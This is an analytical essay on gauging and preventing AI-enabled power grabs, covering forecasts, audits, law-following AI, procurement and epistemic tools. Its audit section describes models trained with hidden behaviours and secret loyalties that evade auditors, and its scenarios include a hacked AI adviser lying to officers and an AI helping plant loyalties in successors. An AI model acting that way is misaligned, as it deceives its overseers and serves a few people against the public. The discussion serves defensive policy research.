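When experts disagree about how fast AI will improve, it helps to ask them what would happen at each speed. A conditional forecast gives the chance of an event if some other thing is true. LEAP's 25% is one, and a planner can turn it into an overall probability with this formula:

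P(A) = P(R) × P(A given R) + P(not R) × P(A given not R)

Here A means that two of the eight large democracies turn authoritarian by 2040, and R means that AI progress is rapid. Apart from LEAP's 25%, the numbers in this example are invented. Say the chance of A is 5% if progress isn't rapid.

- If rapid progress has a 20% chance, the overall probability is 0.2 × 25% + 0.8 × 5% = 9%.
- If rapid progress has a 60% chance, it is 0.6 × 25% + 0.4 × 5% = 17%.

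Two people who agree completely about politics can still reach estimates that differ by almost a factor of two because they disagree about AI progress. The invented 5% matters less. Lowering it to 1% would change the results to 5.8% and 15.4%. A team that wants a better overall estimate should therefore probably work on its forecast of AI progress before refining the 5%.

Both results are consistent with the panel's unconditional forecast of about two authoritarian countries, because that forecast is a median. The total could stay at two in most futures but reach four in 17%.

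It's hard to find a good estimate of the chance of rapid progress, even in LEAP's surveys. A 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's ...*, quotes the institute's question, which asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best match for what had happened. This differs from asking how likely each speed is. Suppose a panellist gives rapid progress a 30% chance and thinks everyone will recognise it if it comes. They would then expect a 30% chance that almost the whole panel chooses "rapid" and a 70% chance that almost nobody does. They could reasonably answer 30%, the mean of that forecast, or close to zero, its median. According to comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its report after criticism on this point.

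One criticism in the same post is that even the slowest scenario describes something close to human-level AI. In the ninth wave, the institute summarised slow progress as AI that is only a capable assistant to human workers, which sounds less extreme. But a planner who thinks AI might stall should ask about that possibility separately.

A conditional forecast doesn't establish what causes what. Worlds with rapid AI progress may also have a tenser rivalry between the United States and China, which could damage democracy by itself. The 20-point gap between 25% and the invented 5% would then include some harm that slowing AI down wouldn't prevent.

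Forecasts conditional on rapid progress are also of little use for choosing an intervention, since few funders can affect the pace of progress. Forethought considers the risk of a coup especially significant if one AI project is far more capable than its competitors or if armies deploy fully autonomous systems. A planner could ask forecasters how likely a coup is by 2040 if an army deploys such systems without settling whose orders they must refuse, and how likely it is if the army settles this first. Buyers and legislators can affect whether this is settled before deployment, and the difference between the two estimates would at least suggest how much it matters.

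Davidson declined to put a number on the risk of a coup in the next five years, but said he wouldn't see a risk at all if it weren't for the possibility of an intelligence explosion. He couldn't rule out that AI research would be automated in three years, that a few people would control superintelligent AI a year later, and that a power grab would follow a year after that. Anyone who thinks such an explosion is very unlikely within five years can therefore put the short-term risk of a coup close to zero without disputing anything else he says.

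### Asking experts in a structured way

Structured elicitation means collecting expert judgments by a fixed procedure, so that the answers depend less on who talks most or is most senior. In the Delphi method, the experts first answer alone. A facilitator then shows everyone the range of answers and the reasons for them, without naming who gave them, and the experts can revise their answers over several rounds.

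The method might show why the guesses in the AI Futures range differ tenfold. Kastner's scenario assumes that developers can give AI systems the goals they want, that outsiders can't reliably check those goals, that one company has a commanding lead, and that its head is hungry for power. A facilitator could ask forecasters how likely each assumption is, given the ones before it. Two people who gave 2% and 20% may turn out to disagree about only one assumption. The facilitator would also pass on objections. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* guessed, with low confidence, that the story's subtle political manipulation could hardly raise the odds of a dictatorship more than tenfold, and thought those odds were tiny to begin with. If they started at one in 10,000, a tenfold increase would leave them at about one in 1,000, far below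 the team's lowest guess. The forecasters could then focus on the starting odds.

Delphi could also help with the routes that have no forecasts, if the facilitator found something to measure. For economic forces, experts could estimate the chance that labour's share of US GDP falls from about 60% to below 40% by 2040. For epistemic interference, they could estimate the chance that most adults will get their news mainly from two companies' AI assistants. These questions only cover preconditions, since people might keep their political power after either change.

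However, more rounds may not bring agreement. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the domain experts were more pessimistic, particularly about AI, and that four months of discussion moved neither group much. A planner who meets the same stalemate should keep both views and check whether they favour different interventions. A median on its own also hides both disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) found that each made up about half the total variation in LEAP forecasts.

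Another method is to give more weight to experts who have done well. In the version developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, experts answer test questions to which the facilitator knows, or will soon know, the answers. Those whose ranges are both accurate and reasonably narrow get more weight. Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index* describes 153 questions about US democracy on the forecasting site Metaculus that could serve as test questions. One is whether a party will keep an opponent off the ballot in a state election in 2026, which forecasters put at 3.5%.

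But skill at such questions may not carry over to the ones that matter here. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 tournament questions, out of 172, that had known answers by 2025. Participants' accuracy on these had almost no correlation with how worried they were about long-term risks, so giving more weight to the most accurate forecasters would have little effect on the tournament's long-term estimates. Weighting by accuracy still makes sense for forecasts of the next year or two.

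The median of all participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation. It is a good idea to combine many answers to the same question, but not to average answers to different questions.

### How accurate such forecasts have been

The most encouraging evidence on long-range political forecasting comes from *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024). The study used predictions that experts made in 1988 and 1997 for the following 5, 10 and 25 years, and compared specialists with generalists on whether countries would acquire nuclear weapons and whether borders would change. The specialists did better on nuclear weapons but not on borders.

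*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* reports the forecasters' scores as AUC, the chance that they gave a higher probability to a case where the event happened than to one where it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On nuclear weapons, specialists scored 0.97 even when forecasting 25 years ahead, and generalists scored 0.89. On borders, the score was only 0.86 even on the easiest task, forecasting five years ahead.

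These scores are impressive, but AUC only measures whether forecasters ranked the cases correctly. Someone whose probabilities were all ten times too high could still get a perfect score. The study also deliberately used variables that change slowly and rarely. A nuclear weapons programme usually takes years, whereas Davidson expects the danger of an AI-enabled coup to emerge and be settled within about four years. The specialists' record is a reason to trust experts on which countries are more exposed, but a much weaker one for trusting them on the size or timing of the risk.

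Experts on democracy have overestimated how likely bad events are. Little's *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events* examined 69 potential bad events for US democracy whose likelihood experts had estimated for Bright Line Watch, a group that monitors US democracy. On average, experts gave them a 45% chance, but only 22% happened. The median forecast for each event was more informative. Only one of the 40 events with a median below 50% happened, compared with 13 of the 16 with a median above 75%.

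Little then corrected the forecasts for pessimism and used the median. This cut the average squared error to 0.10, from 0.20 for uncorrected individual forecasts. Always answering 50% would score 0.25. The correction can be drastic, as when it lowered the forecast probability that the Senate would remove its parliamentarian by June 2025 from 50% to 14%. But Little seems to have fitted and tested the correction on the same events, so it may work less well on new ones.

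Forecasters have mostly made the opposite mistake about AI progress, underestimating it. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and domain experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across four such measures, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts 24.6%.

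LEAP's experts also started out too low. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The test was small, though, and a commenter pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved five of the fifteen problems and that earlier models had already solved three between them. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports more mixed results from its 2025 survey, in which forecasters were about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care.

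The two errors can cancel out in the formula for conditional forecasts. Suppose a planner raises the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 60%, because experts have underestimated AI, and halves both political forecasts, because experts on democracy have been too pessimistic. The overall forecast becomes 0.6 × 12.5% + 0.4 × 2.5% = 8.5%, almost the same as the earlier 9%. Both corrections are invented, and LEAP's AI experts may not share the pessimism of political scientists. But two planners could both forecast about 9% and still disagree widely about how likely rapid progress is and how large the political risk would be with or without it.

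Individual forecasters in the tournament also didn't beat either a rule that assumes nothing changes or one that extends the current trend. For extreme power concentration, the no-change rule predicts every year that it won't happen. Those predictions will all be correct unless it does happen, and by then it may be too late to learn from the mistake.

### What a planner can take from these forecasts

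Forecasts can supply a range for how fast AI will progress, if the range is wide, and can help identify which countries are most exposed. They are also useful for near-term political events that affect whether an intervention can happen. LEAP's median expert gives a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. A team drafting release rules could use that forecast to decide how soon to have them ready, but would need to read the wording closely. On June 12, 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The institute didn't count this because the models had already been released.

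These forecasts can't show whether power grabs are more likely than the other two routes, because the other two have no probabilities. A team that treats the missing probabilities as zero will fund only coup prevention. The forecasts also don't cover how long a regime would last or how bad it would be. The index behind LEAP's 25% doesn't distinguish a government that would fall within five years from one that nobody could ever remove.

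Planners most need an estimate of how much each intervention would change these probabilities, but nobody has published one. The closest is a question in the Council on Foreign Relations survey about what would make AI capabilities more concentrated or more widely spread. 43% of respondents thought a binding international treaty would concentrate them, perhaps because they imagined something like nuclear arms control. That result is a useful warning about shift effects, but it doesn't measure how large the change would be.

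Davidson's two figures give a rough ceiling on the benefit of removing AI's contribution to the risk of a US coup. If AI raises that risk from 2% to 10% over 30 years, an intervention that only removes AI's contribution can reduce it by at most eight percentage points. Anyone using these probabilities to rank interventions first needs to estimate how much of those eight points each one, such as an audit or a procurement rule, would remove.

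## Judging governance and institutional interventions

A planner who can't estimate how much an intervention would lower the risk can still learn a lot about it by asking five questions. Which step towards concentrated power would it block? What evidence is there that it works? Who has to agree to it? How long would it take to set up? Could the person it is meant to stop remove it?

The last question is easy to forget because most safety rules don't face a determined opponent. 80,000 Hours warns that power-seeking people in authority might scrap safeguards once these become inconvenient. Forethought accepts this but still expects safeguards to help, because some can't be changed without another party's consent, and those that are well justified and impose little burden are harder to argue away. Many leaders might also try to seize power only if they had an easy opportunity, in which case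 even a removable safeguard could prevent most attempts. That seems plausible, but nobody has tested it.

The table gives rough answers to four of the questions for seven interventions. The times are guesses.

| Intervention | Step it blocks | Who must agree | Time needed | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits for secret loyalties | Hiding a loyalty in a model that others will use | The developer, which must open up its models and training records | Months to start, years to do reliably | The developer's head, unless a law or a customer requires audits |
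| Transparency duties | Building up capabilities in secret | Developers or a legislature | Months by company policy, years by law | Whoever made the rule, against objections from those who use the information |
| Whistleblower protection | Keeping insiders quiet | A legislature | A year or more | The legislature, or an employer that replaces its staff with AI |
| Wider access to the best models | Keeping the best capabilities for a few people | Developers, and governments where a capability is dangerous | Months | The developer, by keeping its next model to itself |
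| Law-following AI in government | Carrying out illegal orders | Developers and government departments | Years | A head of state who can have the systems retrained |
| Procurement rules | Giving one supplier or one leader control of military AI | The ministry that buys the systems | One purchasing cycle | The ministry, except for terms that need the supplier's consent |
| AI for legislatures and courts | Outmanoeuvring the bodies that check the executive | The legislature, which sets the budget | One or two budget years | A majority loyal to the executive |

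The table has no column for evidence because most of the entries would be the same. Audits seem to be the only one of the seven interventions supported by a sizeable experiment. The case for the others rests on arguments, with some support from research on coups.

### Audits for secret loyalties

An alignment audit takes place after someone could have hidden a loyalty in a model and before a ministry installs it. Ordinary testing isn't enough, because a secretly loyal model may behave perfectly during tests. Forethought therefore wants auditors to see the model's internal workings, its training data and ideally the code and logs from its development, where tampering might have left traces.

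*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compares auditing tools on 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. The behaviours ranged from flattery to secret geopolitical loyalties. An AI investigator examined each model many times and ended each run with ten guesses about what was hidden. At least one guess was right in about 36% of runs when the investigator could only chat with the model, and in about 58% when it also had the best tool.

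It's hard to say what a real audit would achieve. Every model tested had a behaviour to find, and the investigator started with that information, so the 58% doesn't show how often an audit would wrongly flag a model that had none. The average also includes behaviours like flattery, which are easy to spot in ordinary conversation and have little to do with seizing power. But the investigator was one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a stronger one might have done better. Some tools found good evidence when Sheshadri and colleagues tested them separately, but didn't help the investigator because it used them too little or drew the wrong conclusions, so better tools may not be enough without a better investigator.

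Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the model, which limits how much repeating a weak audit helps. If some models are much harder to audit than others, a second audit will tend to miss the same ones as the first. At least one of the two audits would then succeed less often than the 82% (1 − 0.42²) expected if each had an independent 58% chance of success.

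Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, report that people can already train simple secret loyalties into openly available models and get them past auditors who only query the model from outside. They also mention a leading commercial model that systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* lists measuring how well existing defences perform against secret loyalties as work still to do. A secret loyalty has to serve somebody in particular, which Kwon and colleagues see as an advantage for defenders. Auditors could list the likely beneficiaries, such as the company's head or a foreign government, and look for signs of favouritism towards each.

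An audit covers only the version of a model the auditors saw. Forethought suggests taking a digital fingerprint of the model right after training and storing it in several safe places, so people can later check whether anyone has altered the model. A fingerprint won't help if the auditors missed a secret loyalty, which becomes more likely if one developer is far ahead. Outsiders wouldn't know that developer's latest techniques, and its own auditors would rely on AI systems that might be compromised. Audits are probably most useful while several developers have similar capabilities.

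### Transparency, whistleblowers and access

A company could also misuse a model that has no hidden loyalty, by secretly using it for work on weapons or political strategy. Transparency duties would make this harder to hide. Forethought wants developers to disclose what their models can do, including models used only internally, as well as who uses them and with how much computing power. It also wants them to publish their safeguards, their assessment of the risk of a coup, and their model specs, which describe how the models should behave. Details too sensitive for the public would go to company staff, government officials, expert bodies and legislators from all the major parties. Including the opposition matters because a duty to tell only the government would give the information to one of the possible culprits.

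Disclosure helps only if other people or institutions understand what is disclosed and have the will and the means to act on it. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that she isn't sure how easily even powerful people could distinguish normal corruption and collusion from a deal that would cost them their power forever. Rich people might also accept such a deal, because anyone who owns capital could become very wealthy.

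Whistleblower protection helps when a company's disclosures are incomplete or false, but it depends on a human witness. A company that replaces its engineers with AI loses its potential whistleblowers, even if the law protecting them doesn't change. Forethought proposes AI whistleblowing, in which AI systems alert independent parties when someone asks them for help with a coup. This could be a good substitute, but such requests may be hard to recognise, because some of the work would look like ordinary lobbying and some patterns would only show up over many sessions. Forethought therefore also recommends that companies keep logs and review them later.

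Wider access to the best models addresses a different problem: a few people could have much better AI than everyone who might stop them. Making everything public would solve this but also give dangerous capabilities to terrorists and hostile states. Forethought would widely share AI that helps with strategy, but give powerful hacking capabilities first to the people who secure critical systems. It would give employees and auditors access to AI that does AI research, so that nobody could use it to give models loyalties the others can't detect. It would not share military capabilities widely, but would have several government bodies oversee them.

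Even with wider access, Hadshar expects a large gap to remain. Governments and the biggest companies have more data and can afford more computing power, and she thinks only they will have the very best models. A developer could also share last year's model and keep the new one to itself. Wider access would probably narrow the gap without closing it, and it's unclear how small the gap has to be before a legislature or a newspaper can keep up.

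### What existing laws cover

Recent AI laws deal mostly with safety, though some of their provisions would also help against power concentration. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. They must also send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The Act also protects some employees who report dangers. The provisions on internal use and whistleblowers matter most here, since a plot inside a company would probably start with models that nobody outside can use.

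However, the Act defines catastrophic risk as a danger that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes the control of its developer or user. A model that quietly obeys the company's head doesn't fit this definition well, so the Act might not protect an engineer who reported it, especially since, as Forethought notes, inserting a secret loyalty may not be illegal.

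New York's RAISE Act also focuses on safety plans and incident reports. The EU AI Act defines risk more broadly, to include serious harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, so it could in principle cover a secret loyalty in a leading general-purpose model. But it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, the systems that someone plotting to seize power would most want to control. The White House Accord, an agreement between the US president and leading AI companies, is voluntary, so a company could abandon it when it started to matter.

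None of the three laws specifies whose orders a government's own military AI should refuse. A planner who wants such a rule will have to look for it in model specs and procurement contracts, or propose a new law.

### Rules for the government's own AI

Law-following AI is a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and others at the Institute for Law & AI. Developers would train AI systems not to break the law, so that a system doing the job of a soldier or civil servant would refuse illegal orders, as a person could. Hadshar calls it a robust policy for government AI. It would block the last step of a coup, in which someone gives the order and AI systems carry it out.

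It's less clear what such a system should do when people disagree about the law. In a constitutional crisis, both sides usually claim to be acting legally, and Forethought says it doesn't know how an AI system should handle contradictory claims. Some dangerous acts may also be legal. In one of Forethought's scenarios, engineers at an AI company ask for ethical limits on the system that will replace them, but management argues that these would hurt productivity. The system obeys any legal instruction, so it could help put secret loyalties into the next generation of AI systems. Forethought would add a separate rule against helping with this.

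In another scenario, a popular president wants AI throughout the executive branch to put presidential directives first, with only minimal legal checks. Officials resign in protest, but the courts allow the plan. An AI system that followed the law as the courts interpreted it would have no reason to refuse. Law-following AI therefore seems to protect much better against an openly illegal military coup than against a president who dismantles the checks on their power step by step, with a court's approval each time.

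Procurement rules can impose some of these limits without a new law. A contract can require safety checks and forbid certain uses, and the government can't change its terms alone. Forethought considers such contracts particularly promising because they are fairly easy to introduce and address much of the risk. It also wants military commands organised so that no single person can direct enough AI systems to stage a coup. Orders might have to pass through several officials, or need approval from several senior ones, possibly with a judge able to veto them. The armed forces have a good reason to resist this, since it could slow them down in a war.

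Hadshar worries that armies, which usually buy things slowly, won't develop a habit of careful vetting and will then have to move very fast when a rival does. The Manhattan Project took only about four or five years once the United States feared that the Nazis would get the bomb first. Vetting rules are therefore most useful if they exist before the emergency. A requirement to buy from several suppliers, like audits, is weakest when one developer has a large lead, and it can't work if only one company has systems good enough to buy.

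The third institutional proposal is to give legislatures and courts AI as good as the executive's. Governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully. With cheap AI labour, a president could investigate every opponent for minor offences, or have thousands of AI lawyers search the constitution for loopholes. A court with a few human clerks would struggle to keep up. Better AI might help a court or parliamentary committee notice what the executive was doing in time to respond.

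The legislature should probably not use the executive's AI supplier, because a bias in that company's models would then affect both the government's proposals and the scrutiny of them. It's also hard to know how much the legislature would achieve with good analysis, because a majority that supports the president might use its new AI to help the executive rather than investigate it. But the proposal gives nobody an army or a veto over AI companies, so its shift effects should be smaller than those of government oversight.

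### What research on coups can teach

Political scientists have much better evidence on what stops coups, although it comes from human armies. Singh's *Seizing Power* draws on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and data on 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000. It describes a coup as a coordination game, in which everyone's best choice depends on what they expect the others to do. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, soldiers find it hard to tell whether a coup will succeed, and choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous. An officer who only wanted to survive would therefore join any coup that seemed more likely than not to succeed, whatever they thought of the government.

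A coup plotter's main task is to appear to be winning. Australian Outlook explains that successful plotters bluff senior officers into believing that most of the army has already changed sides, which Singh calls "making a fact". He found that higher-ranking plotters succeed more often. On his account, neither brute force nor popularity decides the outcome, so safeguards should protect the channels through which officers learn what other officers are doing.

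This applies quite directly to an army in which humans still command but rely on AI for advice. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most officers use the same AI adviser because it is better than its competitors. Coup plotters hack it, and it tells all its users at the same time that the military backs the coup and that the coup has already succeeded. Singh's work is a good reason to use several advisers and to give officers a way to contact one another that doesn't depend on any of them.

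Singh's account is a poor guide to a fully automated army. Robots don't fear execution, and their behaviour needn't depend on who is winning unless their designers make it. Developers could train them to check only whether an order is lawful and comes from the proper authority, which would make bluffing about who is winning useless. But if all the robots were loyal to one person, that person wouldn't need to bluff.

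Buying military AI from several providers looks a lot like counterbalancing, in which a ruler sets up a presidential guard, militarised police or other forces outside the army's chain of command. In *Preventing Coups d’état*, De Bruin (2018) tested the effect of counterbalancing using data on security forces in many countries and sixteen case studies. It made coup attempts less likely to succeed, mainly by giving some soldiers an incentive to resist and less by making coordination between forces harder.

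Counterbalancing has serious drawbacks, though. De Bruin found that counterbalanced regimes don't face fewer coup attempts, according to a summary by Hamilton College, where she teaches. Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021), about her later book, adds that counterbalancing can provoke new attempts by making the army resentful, and that rival forces make an attempt more likely to escalate into a civil war. A reviewer for PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, was also unimpressed by counterbalancing's ability to prevent coups.

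Buying robots from several suppliers makes it harder for one company to control the whole army through secret loyalties. But a second supplier's robots have no careers or privileges to defend, so they would resist a coup only if somebody had trained them to. If every supplier trains its systems to obey the president, having several suppliers offers no protection against the president. Counterbalancing has the same limitation, because rulers use it to protect themselves, and a president could use a personal guard to help dissolve the legislature. Two robot armies with conflicting instructions about who is in charge could also start a civil war, even if the robots didn't resent one another.

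Coups are also only part of the problem. In democratic backsliding there may be no single day on which soldiers have to choose a side, and courts and legislatures matter because they can obstruct each step of the process. But judges rely on officials to carry out their rulings, for example by releasing prisoners or counting votes. If AI systems replace those officials, rulings will have very little effect unless the systems obey courts. AI for judges and law-following AI for ministries are therefore needed together. A court with good AI tools might identify an abuse but have no way of stopping it if the ministries' systems didn't follow the law. And even if those systems did obey courts, judges without AI couldn't keep up with what the government was doing.

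### When an intervention only moves the risk

Hadshar gives two examples of shift effects. Audits could stop a company from keeping a hidden check on its government, and government oversight of AI companies could give officials more power to abuse. The numbers below, all invented, illustrate the oversight example. Suppose that over a fixed period a company and a government each have a 4% chance of carrying out a successful power grab, and that at most one of them will.

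| Invented ledger | Without oversight | With oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Power grab by a company | 4% | 2% |
| Power grab by a government | 4% | 5% |
| Total | 8% | 7% |

Oversight halves the risk from companies, cutting it by two percentage points, but one of those points reappears as risk from the government. The total risk therefore falls by only one point, which somebody who looked only at companies would miss.

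Even that point counts as a gain only if the two outcomes are about equally bad. Let *w* be how many times worse a government power grab would be than a company one. Taking the harm of a company power grab as one unit, the expected harm, in hundredths of a unit, is 4 + 4*w* without oversight and 2 + 5*w* with it. The benefit of oversight is the difference:

(4 + 4*w*) − (2 + 5*w*) = 2 − *w*

If the outcomes are equally bad, *w* is 1 and oversight helps. If the government case is twice as bad, *w* is 2 and the benefit is zero. Above 2, oversight does more harm than good. Someone who thinks a company dictatorship would be twice as bad would set *w* at 0.5, which gives a benefit of 1.5.

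The answer also depends on the least certain estimate, the rise in government risk from 4% to 5%. If the risk rose to 6%, oversight would have no net benefit even if both outcomes were equally bad. If it rose only to 4.5%, the benefit would be 2 − 0.5*w*, and the government case would have to be four times as bad to cancel the gain. Better design might limit the rise. For example, inspectors could report to a committee with members from every major party instead of to the president, and the law could forbid them to give orders to the company. It may be easier to agree on such changes than on the value of *w*.

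Audits may shift less power from companies to governments than oversight does. If an audit removed a company's hidden way of checking the government, such as an off switch, the company could still state in its contract that its systems will refuse to help cancel an election. Because this rule would be public, the company would keep some of its check on the government even after a thorough audit. This wouldn't work with a government that was already planning a power grab, since it would either refuse to sign or buy from another company. A hidden off switch might still stop such a government, but a company able to hide one could also use it for a coup of its own.

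### Whether companies or governments are the greater danger

The ledger separates two questions that people often confuse: who is more likely to seize power, and whose rule would be worse. Hadshar thinks there is no robust answer about which of the two actors to trust more.

A head of state already has an army, a police force and the legal authority to command them, so they can openly demand AI systems that obey them and don't need secret loyalties or a technological lead. Hadshar points out that a head of state could make military AI personally loyal even if many companies with similar systems were competing for the contract, provided that democratic checks had already weakened and the companies didn't refuse together. The danger from governments therefore remains even if AI progress is slow and no developer gets far ahead.

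AI companies have the best models first and know the most about how to hide something in them. Forethought considers the leaders of AI projects the greatest risk for secret loyalties, especially if they have replaced their employees with AI that obeys them. Company leaders also don't answer to voters. But the danger depends more on how fast AI improves. If one company's AI improved so fast that nobody else could check it, the company might be able to take over a government. If several companies were equally advanced, customers could use one company's systems to monitor another's.

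People who would rather be ruled by a company tend to think that governments are inefficient and have bad incentives, and that a firm like Google would be more competent. Those who prefer a government argue that governments represent people and face stronger checks than companies do. But a government that had successfully grabbed power would presumably have removed most of those checks, so they are a better reason to think a government power grab is less likely than to think its results would be milder.

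A planner could therefore use a separate ledger for each scenario. If progress is fast and one developer leads, the company row should start with a higher risk figure, and oversight can remove more risk. If progress is slow and a president is already weakening the courts, giving that president's officials power over AI companies looks much less attractive. Transparency towards the opposition and AI for the courts might be better choices.

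Companies and governments could also end up on the same side. Some people have proposed combining the leading US AI developers in a single national project. This could reduce racing between companies and make it harder for foreign powers to steal the models. But it would also leave no independent developer with systems good enough to check the project's work, and the army and the ministries would all depend on one supplier. In the invented ledger, the two rows would merge, because the same committee of executives and officials might control both the AI and the state. Forethought advises against such a project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. If a project goes ahead, Forethought recommends oversight by legislative committees and courts, ideally with allied countries involved, and letting several organisations sell access to the models.

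## Judging epistemic interventions

Audits, transparency duties and AI for courts all produce information, but it helps restrain people only if others understand it and act on it together. Epistemic interventions aim to help them do so. A small team can often build one without waiting for a legislature, which makes these interventions attractive while governments have other priorities. It is harder to judge whether people who understood their situation better could stop someone from taking power.

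### What the tools would do

Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) describes nineteen tools that near-term AI might make possible. These seem the most relevant to power concentration:

- Provenance tracing follows a claim back through its citations to the original data and shows how reliable each link is.
- Reliability tracking scores public figures on whether their factual claims were accurate, their predictions came true and they kept their promises.
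- Automated forecasting turns a vague question about the future into precise ones and gives a probability for each.
- Automated open-source investigation searches public material, such as financial disclosures, for the likely reasons behind something an organisation did.
- Coordination tools help groups find common ground, negotiate deals or meet allies they didn't know they had.

Most of these tools exist only as designs or early prototypes. A related tool is already in use on the social network X, where bots write community notes, short corrections that appear with a post if enough readers across the political spectrum find them helpful. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) estimates that checking a post and drafting a note costs roughly one to ten cents. Assessing one politician's record might cost from a few cents to hundreds of dollars. A tool that flagged misleading rhetoric in everything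 someone read would cost at least $1 for an hour's reading, and perhaps $100. On these figures, assessments that thousands of readers can share look like better value than a personal checker that runs all day.

Provenance tracing might have helped the council in the Apex AI story, whose economic models predicted collapse if the government blocked Apex's merger. It could have gone like this:

1. An aide to a council member selects the prediction, and the tool breaks it into separate claims about investment, jobs and China's lead.
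2. The tool follows each claim back and finds that four apparently independent forecasts all depend on one model, which runs on Apex systems.
3. It lowers the forecasts' reliability score because of the shared source and Apex's interest in the result.
4. The aide tells the council, which orders a new forecast from people with no connection to Apex.
5. The new forecast is much milder, and the council keeps the plan to block the merger.

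The tool only does the first three steps. The others need an aide with time to look and a council majority willing to upset Apex. The second step could also fail if nobody can tell how an AI system reached its answer. Forethought suggests placing little trust in AI output that lacks sources, which would encourage companies to make their systems easier to check. Errors also add up along a chain of citations. If the tool judged each link correctly 95% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get every link right in a ten-link chain only about 60% of the time.

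Open-source investigation would help earlier, before anyone has made a claim worth tracing. Suppose a defence ministry announces that it has bought robots from a little-known company. A reporter's tool compares the announcement with company registers, earlier contracts and campaign donations, and returns three possible explanations for the purchase, with the evidence for each. One is that the company's new owner used to be the president's campaign treasurer. The reporter confirms this, learns from a source that the owner can update the robots' software remotely, and publishes the story. The opposition forces a hearing, and the legislature withholds the money until somebody else controls the updates.

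Here the tool gave the reporter a lead, but the most important fact came from a person. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026), on tools for strategic awareness, warns that people often hide the most in the situations where such analysis would be most valuable. People would also become more careful about what they reveal once these tools were common. And generating plausible explanations is much easier than knowing which is right, so a careless newsroom could accuse an innocent supplier.

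### Hadshar's argument and the historical record

The fullest case for these tools is Hadshar's half-hour note from April 2026, written in response to sceptics. She made it one-sided on purpose and expected others to argue the opposite. The first forum reply came from a reader who gave up because the note didn't define "epistemic intervention". Hadshar pointed them to Forethought's design sketches.

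Her first premise is that control of information has mattered in past coups and backsliding. For coups she relies on Singh, whose research supports her well. The evidence on backsliding is less consistent, since the studies she cites disagree about what weakens first. In her summary, Levitsky and Ziblatt's *How Democracies Die* (2018) describes leaders first capturing referees such as the courts, then hampering the opposition, and finally changing the constitution and the electoral system. She says that Boese and colleagues found that freedom of expression and civil society usually weaken first.

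The most systematic of these studies, *Institutional Order in Episodes of Autocratization* (Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2022), examined 69 episodes since 1900 in which a democracy became substantially less democratic. Checks by courts, legislatures and other state bodies tended to weaken first, followed by the media and civil society, and then elections. The paper had predicted that the media and civil society would weaken first. A later version, *How Autocratization Unfolds* (2025), found the same order in 63 episodes.

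Other sources put the media first. CIMA, the Center for International Media Assistance, reports that would-be autocrats often target independent media before anything else. The University of Gothenburg's *restrictions to freedom of expression as democracy loses ground*, about V-Dem's data, likewise describes freedom of expression as a frequent first target. They conflict with the other accounts mainly over whether governments undermine the courts or the press first. Sato and colleagues cite a comparison of eight countries with severe declines between 2010 and 2020, in which governments typically repressed the media, universities and civil society before changing formal institutions such as elections. That fits their own finding that elections weaken last.

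Their method can't settle this firmly. They compared 31 indicators, and when one scored higher than another for most of an episode, they inferred that it had declined later. This assumes that a score of three means the same thing on every indicator. If experts rated a country's courts lower than its press from the start, the courts could appear to decline first even if they hadn't changed. The order also varies between countries. The media and civil society weakened earlier in countries with long democratic experience, but later in episodes since 1994 than in those before. These two findings give conflicting predictions for an old democracy that starts to backslide today.

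Even so, Hadshar's first premise still holds, because attacks on information are common wherever they come in the sequence. According to *State of the world 2021* (2022), repression of civil society organisations worsened in 44 countries between 2011 and 2021, more than for almost any other indicator, and government censorship of the media came second. These counts don't show what the attacks caused. A leader might censor the press mainly to protect power already taken from the courts, and better reporting would by then come too late. A funder who waits for censorship before paying for tools may therefore miss the period when judges and legislators most needed them.

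### Whether understanding would block a power grab

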